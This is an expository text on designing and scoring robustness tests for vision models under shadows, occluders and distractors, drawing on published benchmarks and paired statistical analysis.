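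Whether RAFT or GMFlow is the better choice depends on the use. A security camera that raises an alarm when a quarter of the picture moves would do better with RAFT. A robot that estimates its own speed by averaging the motion over the whole picture would probably do better with GMFlow. SEA-RAFT is the safer choice for either, since it had the lowest EPE under moving shadows and almost as few bad pixels as RAFT.

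Under changing intensity, GMFlow had the lowest EPE and SEA-RAFT had the fewest bad pixels. The thesis text describes RAFT as the most stable model in this condition, but SEA-RAFT beat it on both measures.

Errors were much smaller outdoors than under the indoor shadows, but this doesn't show that sunlight is easier. Ge chose the indoor pairs because the effect was obvious in them, while the outdoor pairs came at fixed intervals and may include many in which the shadows hardly moved. A leaf several metres up also casts a shadow with a softer edge than an object close to the surface it shades.

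### How far the Delft results go

Twenty pairs per indoor condition, all from one room, are a small sample. Ge reports that errors varied a lot within each condition, so a few pairs may account for much of a condition's average error. The phone's automatic exposure, focus and white balance were on. When a shadow darkened part of the room, the camera may have brightened everything else, and the models would then have had to handle both changes.

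RAFT and FlowDiffuser were trained on a collection of rendered scenes, GMFlow on real street scenes, and SEA-RAFT on a mixture. Ge suggests that repeated refinement makes a model more robust to shadows than global matching does, and that varied training data also helps. The experiment can't separate the effects of method and training data because the models differed in both.

A more general weakness of the design is that a model could get a perfect score by always reporting zero motion. A zero-motion test therefore needs companion clips in which something really moves.

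The same laboratory's follow-up addresses several of these problems. Reijalt and colleagues built FlowFactor, a set of 1,000 real frame pairs. In 250 of them, the scene is still but the brightness, shadows or glare change. The others contain large movements, occlusion or repetitive textures. The main comparisons use versions of each model trained on the same two synthetic datasets, but the models' developers did the training, so some details may differ.

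In one example with drastic lighting changes, the model GMA predicted almost no motion, while a small version of SEA-RAFT predicted movement that wasn't there. The two models have similar scores on KITTI, the standard benchmark of real street scenes. A larger version of SEA-RAFT, trained on more data, was one of the best models in Ge's study. The extra data may not explain its better performance, because Reijalt and colleagues found that adding synthetic training data did not reliably improve results on FlowFactor.

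Models that did well on FlowFactor's lighting pairs tended to do well on Slow Flow, a separate collection of real high-speed video, with a rank correlation of 0.75 (1 would mean the same order). Among the strongest models, however, those that were best at large movements tended to do worse on the lighting pairs, as you would expect if some models pass zero-motion tests partly because they report little motion in general. FlowFactor's lighting score combines shadows with glare and changes in intensity, so it doesn't give a separate result for shadows.

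The design also suits models that mark which parts of a picture are moving. *Moving Regions, Not Moving Objects* (2026) includes clips in which the correct answer is that nothing in the scene moves. The usual score, the overlap between the marked and true regions, is undefined for these clips because the true region is empty, so the test counts wrongly marked pixels instead. If a program then expands each marked patch to the whole object it belongs to, a small error can lead it to mark an entire still object as moving.

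### Shadows that look like lane lines

A shadow that stays still on the road can mislead a lane detector, the program that finds the lane lines for a self-steering car, just by having the right shape. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present LanEvil++, a benchmark of 14 misleading road patterns, each at five severity levels. They chose the patterns partly from US and British crash records, which list shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views among the causes of accidents.

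Four of the patterns are the shadows of streetlights, fences, rails and wires. In low sun, streetlights and fences cast long, thin shadows along the road. Rails can leave bright strips of sunlight between their shadows, with nearly the colour and shape of painted lines. A detector may also mistake a wire's shadow, or the lit gap between two wire shadows, for a line. These four shadows all come from ordinary roadside objects, whereas some other tests involve searching for a shadow that makes a model fail. The other ten patterns are types of road damage (such as cracks and tyre marks), reflections, and traffic that hides the lines.

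Zhang and colleagues built 94 scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and varied the shadows by changing the angle and strength of the light. The test set has 50,292 images, of which 6,441 contain one of the shadows and 2,051 are matching images without the shadow. The training set has another 40,000 images without any of the patterns.

That training set keeps the effect of an unfamiliar simulator from being mistaken for the effect of the misleading patterns. When Zhang and colleagues tested a detector trained on real highway images, its F1 score was 96.77% on the matching real test and 48.34% on LanEvil++. Further training on the clean simulator images raised the LanEvil++ score to 62.92%, so a good part of the original gap came from the unfamiliar simulator. In the main experiment, they trained all seven detectors on the clean simulator images before the test.

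The two scores measure different things. Accuracy is the share of true lane points for which the detector's point is within 20 pixels. For the F1 score, a lane counts as found if more than 85% of its points are right, and then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where precision $P$ is the share of reported lanes that are real and recall $R$ is the share of real lanes that the detector found. Say a road has three lane lines, and a detector finds all of them perfectly but also reports the shadow of a fence as a fourth. Its accuracy is still 100%, because accuracy considers only the true lines. Precision is 75%, recall is 100% and F1 is about 86%. A test of shadows that resemble lane lines needs a score that counts false alarms, and accuracy alone does not.

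On average, the patterns cost the detectors 5.27 points of accuracy and 10.49 points of F1. By category, the averages over the seven detectors are:

| Pattern | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Accuracy drop | F1 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows | 83.77% | 76.57% | 7.20 | 12.80 |
| Reflections | 79.86% | 72.91% | 6.95 | 13.39 |
| Traffic | 77.86% | 74.90% | 2.96 | 7.20 |
| Road damage | 80.43% | 77.84% | 2.59 | 3.92 |

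Zhang and colleagues conclude that shadows do the most harm, but this is true only for accuracy, since reflections did slightly more harm to F1. The shadow scenes were the easiest to begin with, so accuracy was still higher with shadows than with reflections or traffic.

GANet, one of the more accurate detectors, lost the most accuracy under shadows, falling from 93.02% to 83.44%. The older, less accurate SCNN fell from 70.33% to 65.38%. GANet was still much more accurate with shadows than SCNN was without them.

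Severity mattered more than the choice of detector. Across all patterns, the mildest level reduced accuracy by 2.51 points and the strongest by 19.07. These figures don't fit a simple average of 5.27, because the mean of five equally weighted levels would be 5.82 even if levels two to four did no more harm than level one. Either the mild levels contributed more images, or the figures cover different sets of models. An overall average is therefore a poor guide to how a detector handles the strongest shadows, and testers should report each level.

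In a small trial with 100 images per combination, GANet lost 9.1 to 9.4 points when a shadow appeared together with one of the other patterns, compared with 9.6 under shadows alone. These results show no sign that two factors make each other worse, but the images differ, so they don't prove that a second pattern adds nothing.

Vision-language models built for driving answered questions about short clips, and ChatGPT graded the answers. Shadows lowered the grade by only 0.56 points on average, while traffic lowered it by about 3.3. I would not take this as evidence that the models are robust to shadows, because a model can describe a road correctly without locating its lines to within 20 pixels.

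### From wrong lines to wrong steering

A lane detector's mistake matters if the car acts on it, so Zhang and colleagues connected two driving systems to the simulator in a closed-loop test, in which the model's actions change what it sees next. They used eight scenes, two from each category, and ran each five times. A run counted as a failure if the car drifted more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds.

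LMDrive, which steers with a vision-language model, failed in 77.5% of cases with the patterns and 11.25% without them. This difference is strong evidence that the patterns affect steering, but it combines all four categories, and eight scenes are too few to show how much of it is due to shadows. In one scene with the shadow of a rail, LMDrive hit the side of the road. OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, drifted beyond the limit in 92.31% of frames with road damage, and tyre marks led it into a wall.

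Zhang and colleagues then tested small robots on a tabletop model of a road, using adjustable lamps to cast shadows and textured patches to imitate road damage. A robot with a conventional lane detector completed 32 of 40 runs without these patterns and 9 of 40 with them. Another robot, steered by vision-language models, completed 23 without them and 4 with them. The first robot moved at 0.2 metres per second and chose among only three commands (left, right or straight on) every half second. A real car steers more finely and has other sensors, so these rates don't apply to real roads.

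The best evidence from real roads comes from the first version of the benchmark, *LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers mounted a camera on a vehicle and drove the same highways and city streets repeatedly in different weather and at different times of day. They picked 1,400 images containing the 14 patterns, along with normal images of corresponding scenes, and labelled them by hand. A detector trained on real highway images lost 13.55 points of accuracy under shadows, 12.84 under reflections, 8.61 behind traffic and 7.48 on damaged roads.

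The order is the same as in the simulator, which supports using simulated shadows to find which kinds of pattern cause trouble. The larger drops don't show that real shadows are worse, because the detector had different training and the researchers chose the images by hand. They also drove a real car through a shadow with its steering assistance on and saw it veer noticeably. Nobody else can repeat that test, because a confidentiality agreement kept them from giving details of the vehicle.

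## Building tests with occluders and distracting objects

An occluder hides part of an object, whereas a shadow only darkens it. When a parked van hides a pedestrian's legs, the detector has to find the person from a head and torso, so a test with occluders measures how well a model performs when evidence is missing. A distractor is irrelevant to the task but may trigger a response from the model, whether or not it hides anything. For example, a life-sized picture of a woman on a bus-stop poster two metres from the pedestrian hides no part of the pedestrian, but it adds a human figure that the detector should ignore.

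Many objects both hide part of the target and add distracting detail. A van, for example, also adds wheels, windows and lettering to the image. A plain grey panel with the same outline would hide just as much but add far less, so a tester needs both versions to find out which effect made the model miss the target.

### Computing the hidden fraction

The hidden fraction of an object is the share of its pixels that the occluder covers. Computing it takes two masks, which are maps of the pixels that belong to the object. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, render each indoor scene from one camera position with the occluder and without it, and count the object's visible pixels both times. The hidden fraction is then

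$$h = 1 - \frac{|M_{\text{occ}}|}{|M_{\text{ref}}|},$$

where $M_{\text{occ}}$ is the mask with the occluder present and $M_{\text{ref}}$ the mask without it. If a pedestrian covers 4,000 pixels without the van and 2,600 with it, the van hides 35%.

The figure depends on what counts as the whole object. Suppose a litter bin hides another 1,000 pixels of the pedestrian in both renderings. The formula still gives 35%, because the renderings differ only in whether the van is present. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, divide the number of hidden pixels by the number in the complete object, which here gives 2,400 out of 5,000, or 48%. The lower figure measures the effect of the van alone, and the higher one measures how much of the pedestrian is hidden in total. A test report should state which it uses.

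A tester who pastes an occluder into a photograph doesn't need a second rendering to count the hidden pixels, because they are the overlap between the two objects' masks. Bounding boxes are a poor substitute for masks. The box around a walking pedestrian also contains the road between the legs, so an occluder can cover a tenth of the box without hiding any of the person.

### Why equal fractions can differ in difficulty

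A cow's flank is large and nearly featureless, while its head is small and distinctive. A post that hides 15% of the cow reduces a model's accuracy only a little if it covers the flank, but may reduce it a lot if it covers the head. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found a similar difference between body parts in pedestrians. To account for this, a tester can record which parts the occluder covers, or keep it over the same part while increasing the fraction hidden.

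The occluder's shape matters too. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, compared solid grey boxes with grids and slanting lines that hid similar shares of the object, much as a wall and a fence might. They call the difference diffuseness, the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that don't belong to the occluder. For an isolated square $n$ pixels wide, counting the four nearest neighbours of each pixel, this comes to

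$$\frac{4n}{4n^2} = \frac{1}{n},$$

so single pixels have a diffuseness of 1 and 16-pixel squares one of about 0.06.

Swin, the best classifier in the study by Kassaw and colleagues, was nearly as accurate as people when boxes hid much of the object, but clearly less accurate than people when grids and lines did. They put the difference between the two kinds of occluder at about 9 points when 70% to 90% of the object was hidden. In a second experiment with evenly spaced squares, Swin fell further behind people when the squares were 4 pixels wide or less than when they were 8 or more.

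They attribute this to Swin being a transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into small patches (here usually 4 by 4 pixels) and learns which ones to combine. A large box covers some patches and leaves others clear, so the network can rely on the clear ones, but a fine grid covers part of nearly every patch. Maps of the patches a related model used are consistent with this explanation. However, only five people took part in each experiment, and the fences were drawn grey lines, without the colours, textures and movement of real leaves.

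### What IRUO found about people and models

Kassaw and colleagues built their main test set, Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), from OVIS, a collection of videos in which objects often block each other. They cropped 88,000 pictures of 23 kinds of object, such as parrots and tigers. OVIS already had labels for three levels of occlusion: none, up to half of the object, and more than half. The researchers trained every model only on unoccluded pictures.

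For the human study, 20 people each classified 200 pictures from a set of 552. Kassaw and colleagues had filtered out blurred and very small pictures, so that those flaws would not pass for occlusion, and they dropped the two weakest participants from the results. These are some of the accuracies:

| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |
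| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

VGG-16 and ResNeXt-50 are convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters across the image. Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of images. Swin trained with Mixup was far ahead of the convolutional networks and only 2.8 points behind people at the hardest level. That gap is about five of the 184 pictures at that level, too few to show that people are better. People also lost 14.7 points between the first column and the last, so information lost from the pictures probably explains much of Swin's 16.8-point drop.

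CompositionalNet, which its developers designed to handle occlusion, came last, although it had done well on a smaller set of vehicle images. The models that did best on unoccluded pictures generally also did best on occluded ones.

### Natural or pasted occluders

Kassaw and colleagues also pasted artificial occluders onto the unoccluded IRUO pictures: white, black, noisy and zebra-striped boxes, and cut-out objects from other photographs. With more than half of the object hidden, these are the accuracies of three models on the full test set:

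| Occluder | Swin with Mixup | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Natural | 59.7% | 46.8% | 47.7% |
| Pasted objects | 73.1% | 41.3% | 35.4% |
| Black boxes | 78.9% | 54.0% | 25.8% |
| Zebra-striped boxes | 75.4% | 40.5% | 15.6% |

Natural occluders lowered Swin's score by almost 30 points and black boxes by only about 10, so a test with black boxes would have made it look much more robust than it was. The same test would have understated the robustness of ViT, another transformer.

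Part of Swin's larger drop may be caused by something other than the occluders. Pasting in occluders gives a paired test, which compares the same picture with and without an occluder. The naturally occluded pictures come from different moments in the videos, when the scene may be more crowded or the animals may be moving faster. "More than half" also covers a wide range of occlusion, and the natural and pasted pictures may be distributed differently within it. When one cat sits in front of another, a model can even classify the hidden cat correctly based on the cat in front.

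Kassaw and colleagues conclude that any of their artificial occluders is good enough for comparing models, because a statistical test showed that the six kinds of occluder did not rank the 14 models at random. This is weak support, because two rankings can agree far more than chance would predict and still disagree badly about one model. With up to half of the object hidden, ViT came eighth under natural occluders and last under every artificial one. Someone choosing between ViT and VGG-16 based on tests with black boxes would have chosen VGG-16, which did worse than ViT under natural occluders.

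When testers paste an occluder onto a photograph, they know exactly how much of the object is hidden, keep the original label and can cover the same photograph in several ways. But a cut-out can have a hard edge, the wrong lighting and no shadow on the ground, and random placement can produce implausible scenes, such as a sofa in the sky. Natural occlusion avoids these artefacts, though it gives coarser occlusion levels and needs more labelling.

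Liu and colleagues' test set, O-Bench, is a compromise that adds generated occluders to real photographs. The researchers used GPT-4o to suggest an occluder that might plausibly appear in each photograph and an image generator to draw it on a transparent background. Their program pasted it at ten random sizes and positions, and they used GPT-4o again to pick the most natural result. People then reduced 40,000 candidates to 1,365 pictures. Everything outside the occluder, including the visible part of the object behind it, stays exactly as it was in the photograph, so the hidden fraction is known.

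O-Bench contains 4,588 questions, such as whether something hides part of a bottle or how many tyres a half-hidden truck has. All 22 VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them in 2025, did worse than people. Many reported occlusion only when it was obvious, and their descriptions of the complete object got worse as more of it was hidden. GPT-4o was also one of the 22. This is a weakness because the pictures that GPT-4o classifies as natural may not be a neutral sample for testing it.

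### Plain patches or recognisable objects

A plain patch hides part of the object and adds little to the image, so its effect is easy to interpret. But a model can pass a test with plain patches and still fail when the occluder is a recognisable object, as *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) showed. The study used 500 pictures of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes, each with two to four cut-out objects, such as animals and furniture, pasted over the vehicle. The cut-outs hid between 60% and 80% of the vehicle in 77% of the pictures.

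Three convolutional networks got 90% to 95% of the uncovered pictures right, but 50.0% to 62.6% of the covered ones. Zhu and colleagues then tried a method that others had developed for plain patches. It adds a Hopfield network, a kind of memory that stores a classifier's internal responses to whole objects and fills in the gaps when a response is incomplete. The method raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% on objects behind plain masks, but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% on the vehicles behind animals and furniture.

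Zhu and colleagues base their explanation on the units inside the classifier, each of which responds to some visual pattern. A plain mask mostly stops units from responding to the hidden part, and a memory such as a Hopfield network can fill those gaps. A cat in front of a car also activates units that respond to fur, so the memory receives a pattern that is wrong as well as incomplete. They add that the Hopfield network may have been too small for their more varied pictures, and the experiment can't rule that out.

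Zhu and colleagues report that people were right 93.3% of the time, but this figure overstates how well people did compared with the models. The models had to choose one of the five vehicles, while the 25 participants typed whatever they saw. The researchers excluded 5,359 of about 24,700 usable answers because the answers matched none of the five categories or more than one. If all of those counted as mistakes, human accuracy would be about 73%, which is still higher than that of any model in the study, including the researchers' own, which combined evidence from separately detected parts and reached 67.0%.

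Even the choice of fill for a plain patch can change a model's score. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the VLM Gemma 3 scored 80% with half of the image masked in black and 51% with half masked in random noise. With three-quarters masked, it scored 74% with black and 13% with noise. Another model, LLaVA, did slightly better with noise than with black when half the image was masked. Gemma 3's low scores with noise came largely from answers that the test classed as "unknown", which made up 36% of its answers with half masked and 78% with three-quarters masked. A tester should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers, and try more than one fill before attributing a drop in score to how much of the image is hidden.

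### The elephant in the living room

Pasting an object into an image can also change a detector's output for objects that the pasted one doesn't cover. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at many positions in a picture of a living room. In some positions, one of the best detectors of the time missed the elephant or labeled it a chair. It also missed a cup and some books that it had detected before the elephant was added, and labeled a chair as a couch.

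To measure the effect, they slid pasted objects across 29 photographs in steps of 5 pixels and compared the detector's boxes with those for the original picture. The score for each position is

$$S = \frac{\text{sum of the overlaps of matched boxes}}{\max(|D|-1,\; |D_0|)},$$

where $|D_0|$ is the number of boxes in the original picture and $|D|$ the number after pasting. Subtracting one makes allowance for the pasted object's own box. Say the detector originally found five objects, one of them vanishes and the other four keep exactly the same boxes. The score is then 4/5, or 0.8. These are the shares of positions at which the score fell below 0.5, which takes a drastic change, and below 0.95:

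| Positions included | Below 0.5 | Below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no other | 4.5% | 9.0% |

Most of the changes came from occlusion, but some occurred when the pasted object hid nothing and could only have acted as a distractor.

Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute this mainly to feature interference. A detector classifies the contents of a rectangular box, which includes background, and the features it computes at each point in the box depend on a wide area around that point. In one example, a detector labeled a partly visible cat a zebra. The label stayed the same when everything outside the cat's box was blanked. It changed to "cat" when the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat were blanked too, and then to "dog" when random noise was added outside the box. In Quanta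 Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, Tsotsos says the last stages of such a network have "everything connected to everything". People who find a scene confusing can look again and attend to one object, which these detectors could not do.

Errors can also spread through non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes and deletes the rest. If the elephant covers a chair and the chair's box disappears, the detector may keep an overlapping box labelled "couch" that the chair's box would have removed. The couch box can then remove another box further away.

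One objection is that the pictures look unnatural. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that cut-outs have abrupt edges seldom found in ordinary photographs, and a detector's training photographs may never have shown an elephant near a bookshelf. The researchers therefore also copied objects to other places within the same picture. Detections still changed, so strange combinations of objects are not the whole explanation. The copies also had cut edges, however, so this test does not rule out an effect from the edges.

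Sivakumar and colleagues' generated pictures are better evidence on this point, because the added objects lowered classifiers' accuracy even though they have no cut edges. Recent models are therefore still sensitive to distractors, but the 2018 percentages apply only to pasted objects and to the detectors of that time.

### Counting objects behind an occluder

Counting tests require a model to work out what an occluder hides. *CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) uses 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, such as bottle caps in rows, with a black box covering part of each pattern. The model is told to assume that the pattern continues behind the box. The test needs a pattern because nobody can tell how many coins from a loose pile are behind a box.

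They score each answer with a symmetric percentage error and average it over all the pictures. For a true count $c$ and an answer $a$, the error in per cent is

$$100 \times \frac{|a-c|}{a+c}.$$

A model that answers 16 when there are 20 bread rolls has an error of 4/36, or 11.1%.

Across four VLMs from 2024, the average error was 21.1% on the original photographs and 27.4% with the box. GPT-4o's error rose only from 13.3% to 14.8%, while Qwen2-VL's rose from 19.0% to 29.3%. Three students had an error of 3.8% on 100 of the photographs with the box. Testing on the original photographs is necessary to measure the box's effect, since most of GPT-4o's 14.8% error was present without it.

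Pothiraj and colleagues separated the two difficulties further by giving models the positions of objects as text. GPT-4o's error on the covered pictures fell to 9.2% when it was given the positions of the visible objects, and to 2.9% when it was also given those of the hidden objects. It therefore had difficulty both finding the visible objects and inferring the hidden ones. The researchers also tested CountGD, a specialised program that counts only visible objects, on a subset of the pictures. Its error rose from 3.2% on the uncovered pictures to 10.3% on the covered ones. That was still lower than any VLM's error on the covered pictures, so a low error in this test doesn't prove that a model has inferred anything about the hidden objects.

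In *Beyond Visible Evidence*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2025) masked 25% to 35% of the objects in a wider range of photographs, where the objects didn't have to form a regular pattern. On the masked test photographs, CountGD was off by 14.4 objects on average, and by 13.4 after training on masked images. A method that also reconstructs the missing visual features reduced the average error to 11.5. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, since the visible part of an irregular scene doesn't determine what is behind the mask.

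Arib and colleagues then tested the programs on KINS, a set of street scenes in which cars and people naturally hide one another. Training on pasted masks reduced CountGD's average error there from 31.8 to 14.3, which suggests that artificial occluders can help prepare a program for natural ones. But a program can't undercount by more than the number of objects present, and few street scenes contain 32 cars, so many of the original errors were probably false alarms. Removing those may account for part of the improvement.

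### When too little is left to see

An occluder can hide so much of an object that the right answer to a question about it is "cannot determine". Zhang and colleagues built SpatialUncertain, a set of 5,928 questions about rendered rooms, to test whether VLMs give that answer when they should. An object counts as fully hidden when less than 5% of it is visible. A model can still answer whether such an object is visible, but should answer "cannot determine" when asked to compare its size or position with another object's. For partly hidden objects, reviewers kept only the questions that people could still answer reliably.

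GPT-5.4 answered 59.0% of the answerable questions correctly but declined only 21.1% of the unanswerable ones, about as often as random guessing would. GPT-5-mini declined 8.4% of the unanswerable questions. GPT-4o declined 63.6%, but it was right on only 43.7% of the answerable questions, so it seems to have been more reluctant to answer in general. Telling GPT-5-mini to check first whether the object was visible raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 8.4% to 30.4%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%. A test with only answerable questions would favour models that always guess.

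### Occluders in video

In a video, the hidden fraction of an object changes over time. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second behind a parked five-metre van disappears completely for about three and a half seconds, while a 12-metre bus passing a standing pedestrian at 10 metres per second hides them for just over one second. Errors are easier to interpret with the van because it adds no motion. The bus is closer to what happens in traffic, or when a robot arm passes in front of the cup it is reaching for, but its motion is also a distraction. In both cases, the tester should record the hidden fraction in every frame and how long any complete disappearance lasts.

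A moving partial occluder can reveal different parts of an object at different times, so a model has to combine the frames. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) reports that masking the frames reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about videos from 74% to 8%. When the testers placed the same masked frames side by side in one image, every model regained most of its lost accuracy. The masked frames contained enough evidence for many of the answers, but the models failed to combine it across time.

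Hiding an object completely tests a model's memory rather than its ability to recognize the object from visible parts. *iSEE* (2026) uses videos in which a cone covers an object and carries it across the frame. With a still camera, once the object had been hidden for more than a second, all the older methods it compared, except one trained on labelled examples, lost track of which object was which. Their scores for picking up the same object again fell by 20 to 36 points. A test with only brief occlusions would not have revealed this failure.

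A tracker may fail in this way because it keeps only a short record. SAM 2, a program that outlines an object and follows it through a video, stores the frame in which the user marked the object and up to six recent frames, according to *MOSEv2* (2025). After a long disappearance, the recent frames show only the occluder, so the program has to recognise the object from the marked frame. This is harder if a pedestrian has turned around behind the van. The MOSEv2 dataset contains difficult videos in which objects disappear and reappear, but some also have low light or bad weather, so a poor overall score doesn't show that occlusion was the cause.

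The shell game is a stricter test of memory. Someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups and swaps the cups several times, and the model has to say where the ball is. No single frame after the ball disappears shows the answer. In March 2026, *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* reported that every VLM it tested scored close to chance, including models that reason before they answer. Some of the reasoning models described swaps that never happened.

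By November, that was out of date for short games. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models still guessed when they had to answer directly. When the models could reason at length first, Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 96% of games with five cup swaps and GPT-6 Sol in 84%. With 16 swaps, Claude Opus 5.5 fell to 34%, about the same as guessing, while GPT-6 Sol fell only to 78%. The number of swaps therefore needs its own severity levels, because the ranking of these two models reversed between five swaps and 16.

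## Reporting accuracy when conditions change

Suppose a tester renders 1,000 street scenes twice, once in plain sun and once with a tree's shadow across the pedestrian, and runs the pedestrian detector on both versions. A version counts as right if the detector finds the pedestrian. These are the (invented) results:

| | Right with shadow | Wrong with shadow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in plain sun | 780 | 140 | 920 |
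| Wrong in plain sun | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| Total | 805 | 195 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 92.0% to 80.5%, a drop of 11.5 percentage points. Only scenes whose result changed contribute to the drop. The detector lost 140 right answers and gained 25, a net loss of 115 out of 1,000 scenes. The error rate rises from 8.0% to 19.5%, almost two and a half times as high. The detector also keeps 780 of its 920 right answers, or 84.8%. Its maker would probably prefer to advertise the 84.8%, while a competitor would cite the increase in errors. If the report prints all four counts, readers can work out either figure.

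Dividing the accuracy after the change by the accuracy before it (80.5 / 92.0) gives 87.5%, which people sometimes report as the share of right answers kept. That figure is too high here because the 25 scenes the model got right only after the change offset some of the 140 it lost.

### Keeping the result for every image

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, sort a classifier's paired results into five outcomes. A harmful flip goes from right to wrong and a correction from wrong to right. A persistent error is the same wrong label twice, a changed error is two different wrong labels, and retained correctness is the right label twice. If $h$, $r$, $s$, $w$ and $k$ are the shares of images with these outcomes, in that order, then

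$$\text{accuracy drop} = h - r, \qquad \text{share of labels that change} = h + r + w.$$

A far more erratic model, with 30% harmful flips and 18.5% corrections, would have the same 11.5-point drop as the detector in the shadow test.

Even the five counts leave out confidence, which matters when a system acts only on confident answers. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a system acts when the model gives its answer a probability of at least 0.8. For two images of the same class, the model gives the right label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. After the change, the right label's probability is 0.6 for one image and 0.2 for the other. For the image at 0.2, the model now gives a wrong label a probability of 0.8, so the system acts on it. If that image started at 0.9, a confident right answer has become a confident wrong one. If it started at 0.6, the system makes a confident mistake on an image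 it didn't act on before, and stops acting on the image that fell from 0.9 to 0.6. Both cases have one harmful flip and one retained right answer, so a tester has to save the answer and confidence for every image to tell them apart.

These records can also save work later. Wei and colleagues added synthetic damage such as blur and noise to images, then ranked the images by the average probability that 44 classifiers assigned to the right label. They compared this ranking with the classifiers' failures on photographs of the same images taken from a screen or a print. For mild recaptures, the 20% of images ranked riskiest accounted for 67% of the screen failures and 45% of the print failures. When the images were ranked by confidence on the undamaged versions, the riskiest 20% accounted for 58% and 36%. A random 20% would account for about 20%. A tester who can stage only a few shadow scenes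 on a real street could choose them in a similar way, though nobody has shown that the method works for shadows.

### How certain the drop is

A different 1,000 scenes would give a slightly different drop. Let $b$ be the number of scenes that turn from right to wrong, $c$ the number that turn from wrong to right and $N$ the total. The standard error of the drop, which measures its typical sampling error, is

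$$SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} = \frac{\sqrt{165 - 13.2}}{1000} \approx 1.23 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 9.1 to 13.9 points. The test therefore clearly contradicts a claim that tree shadows lower the detector's score by at most three points. If the interval had run from 1 to 5 points, the test would not have settled the question.

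McNemar's test checks whether there is any drop at all. If the shadow made no overall difference, each of the 165 scenes that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and $b$ and $c$ would be about equal. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{115^2}{165} \approx 80.$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 80 is overwhelming evidence of a drop. The value doesn't measure the drop's size, since even a half-point drop would give a large value if the test had enough scenes. When the model switches between right and wrong on only a couple of dozen scenes, it is safer to use an exact calculation, like the one for the number of heads in that many coin tosses.

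Ignoring the pairing makes the result less precise. If the tester treated the two versions as unrelated sets of 1,000 images, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{1000} + \frac{0.805 \times 0.195}{1000}} \approx 1.52 \text{ points},$$

and the interval would widen to between 8.5 and 14.5 points. Getting back to the narrower interval without pairing would take about 1,500 images in each set. Pairing helps because a scene that is hard in the sun tends to be hard in shadow too, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison. If the two results were unrelated, pairing would make no difference to the interval.

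Both formulas assume that the scenes are independent. If the 1,000 scenes are 25 frames from each of 40 videos, and the detector nearly always gets a whole video right or wrong, the test is closer to one with 40 independent scenes. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, a study of robot policies, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) deal with this by bootstrapping whole tasks. From their 40 tasks, each with ten starting positions, they draw 40 at random, allowing repeats, keep all ten results for each and recompute the score. The spread of scores over 4,000 such draws gives the interval. For street videos, the tester would draw whole videos in the same way.

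### Absolute and relative drops

With $a_0$ for accuracy on the reference set and $a_1$ for accuracy on the shifted set, the two simplest measures are

$$\text{absolute drop} = a_0 - a_1, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{a_0}.$$

The absolute drop is useful for estimating how many extra mistakes to expect, since 11.5 points means 115 more missed pedestrians per 1,000. The relative drop, here 12.5%, is more useful for comparing tasks on which models start from very different accuracies. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) reports the share of success that robot policies retain when conditions change, which is one minus the relative drop. The policy AVA-VLA falls from 95.00% success to 49.67%, retaining 52% of its success, and CogACT falls from 94.00% to 58.33%, retaining 62%.

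For a model that answers questions, zero may be the wrong floor, because it can get some answers right without seeing the image. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, therefore also run each vision-language model with the image removed. They divide the accuracy drop by the visual gain, which is the accuracy that the image adds:

$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{a_0 - a_{\text{no image}}} \times 100\%.$$

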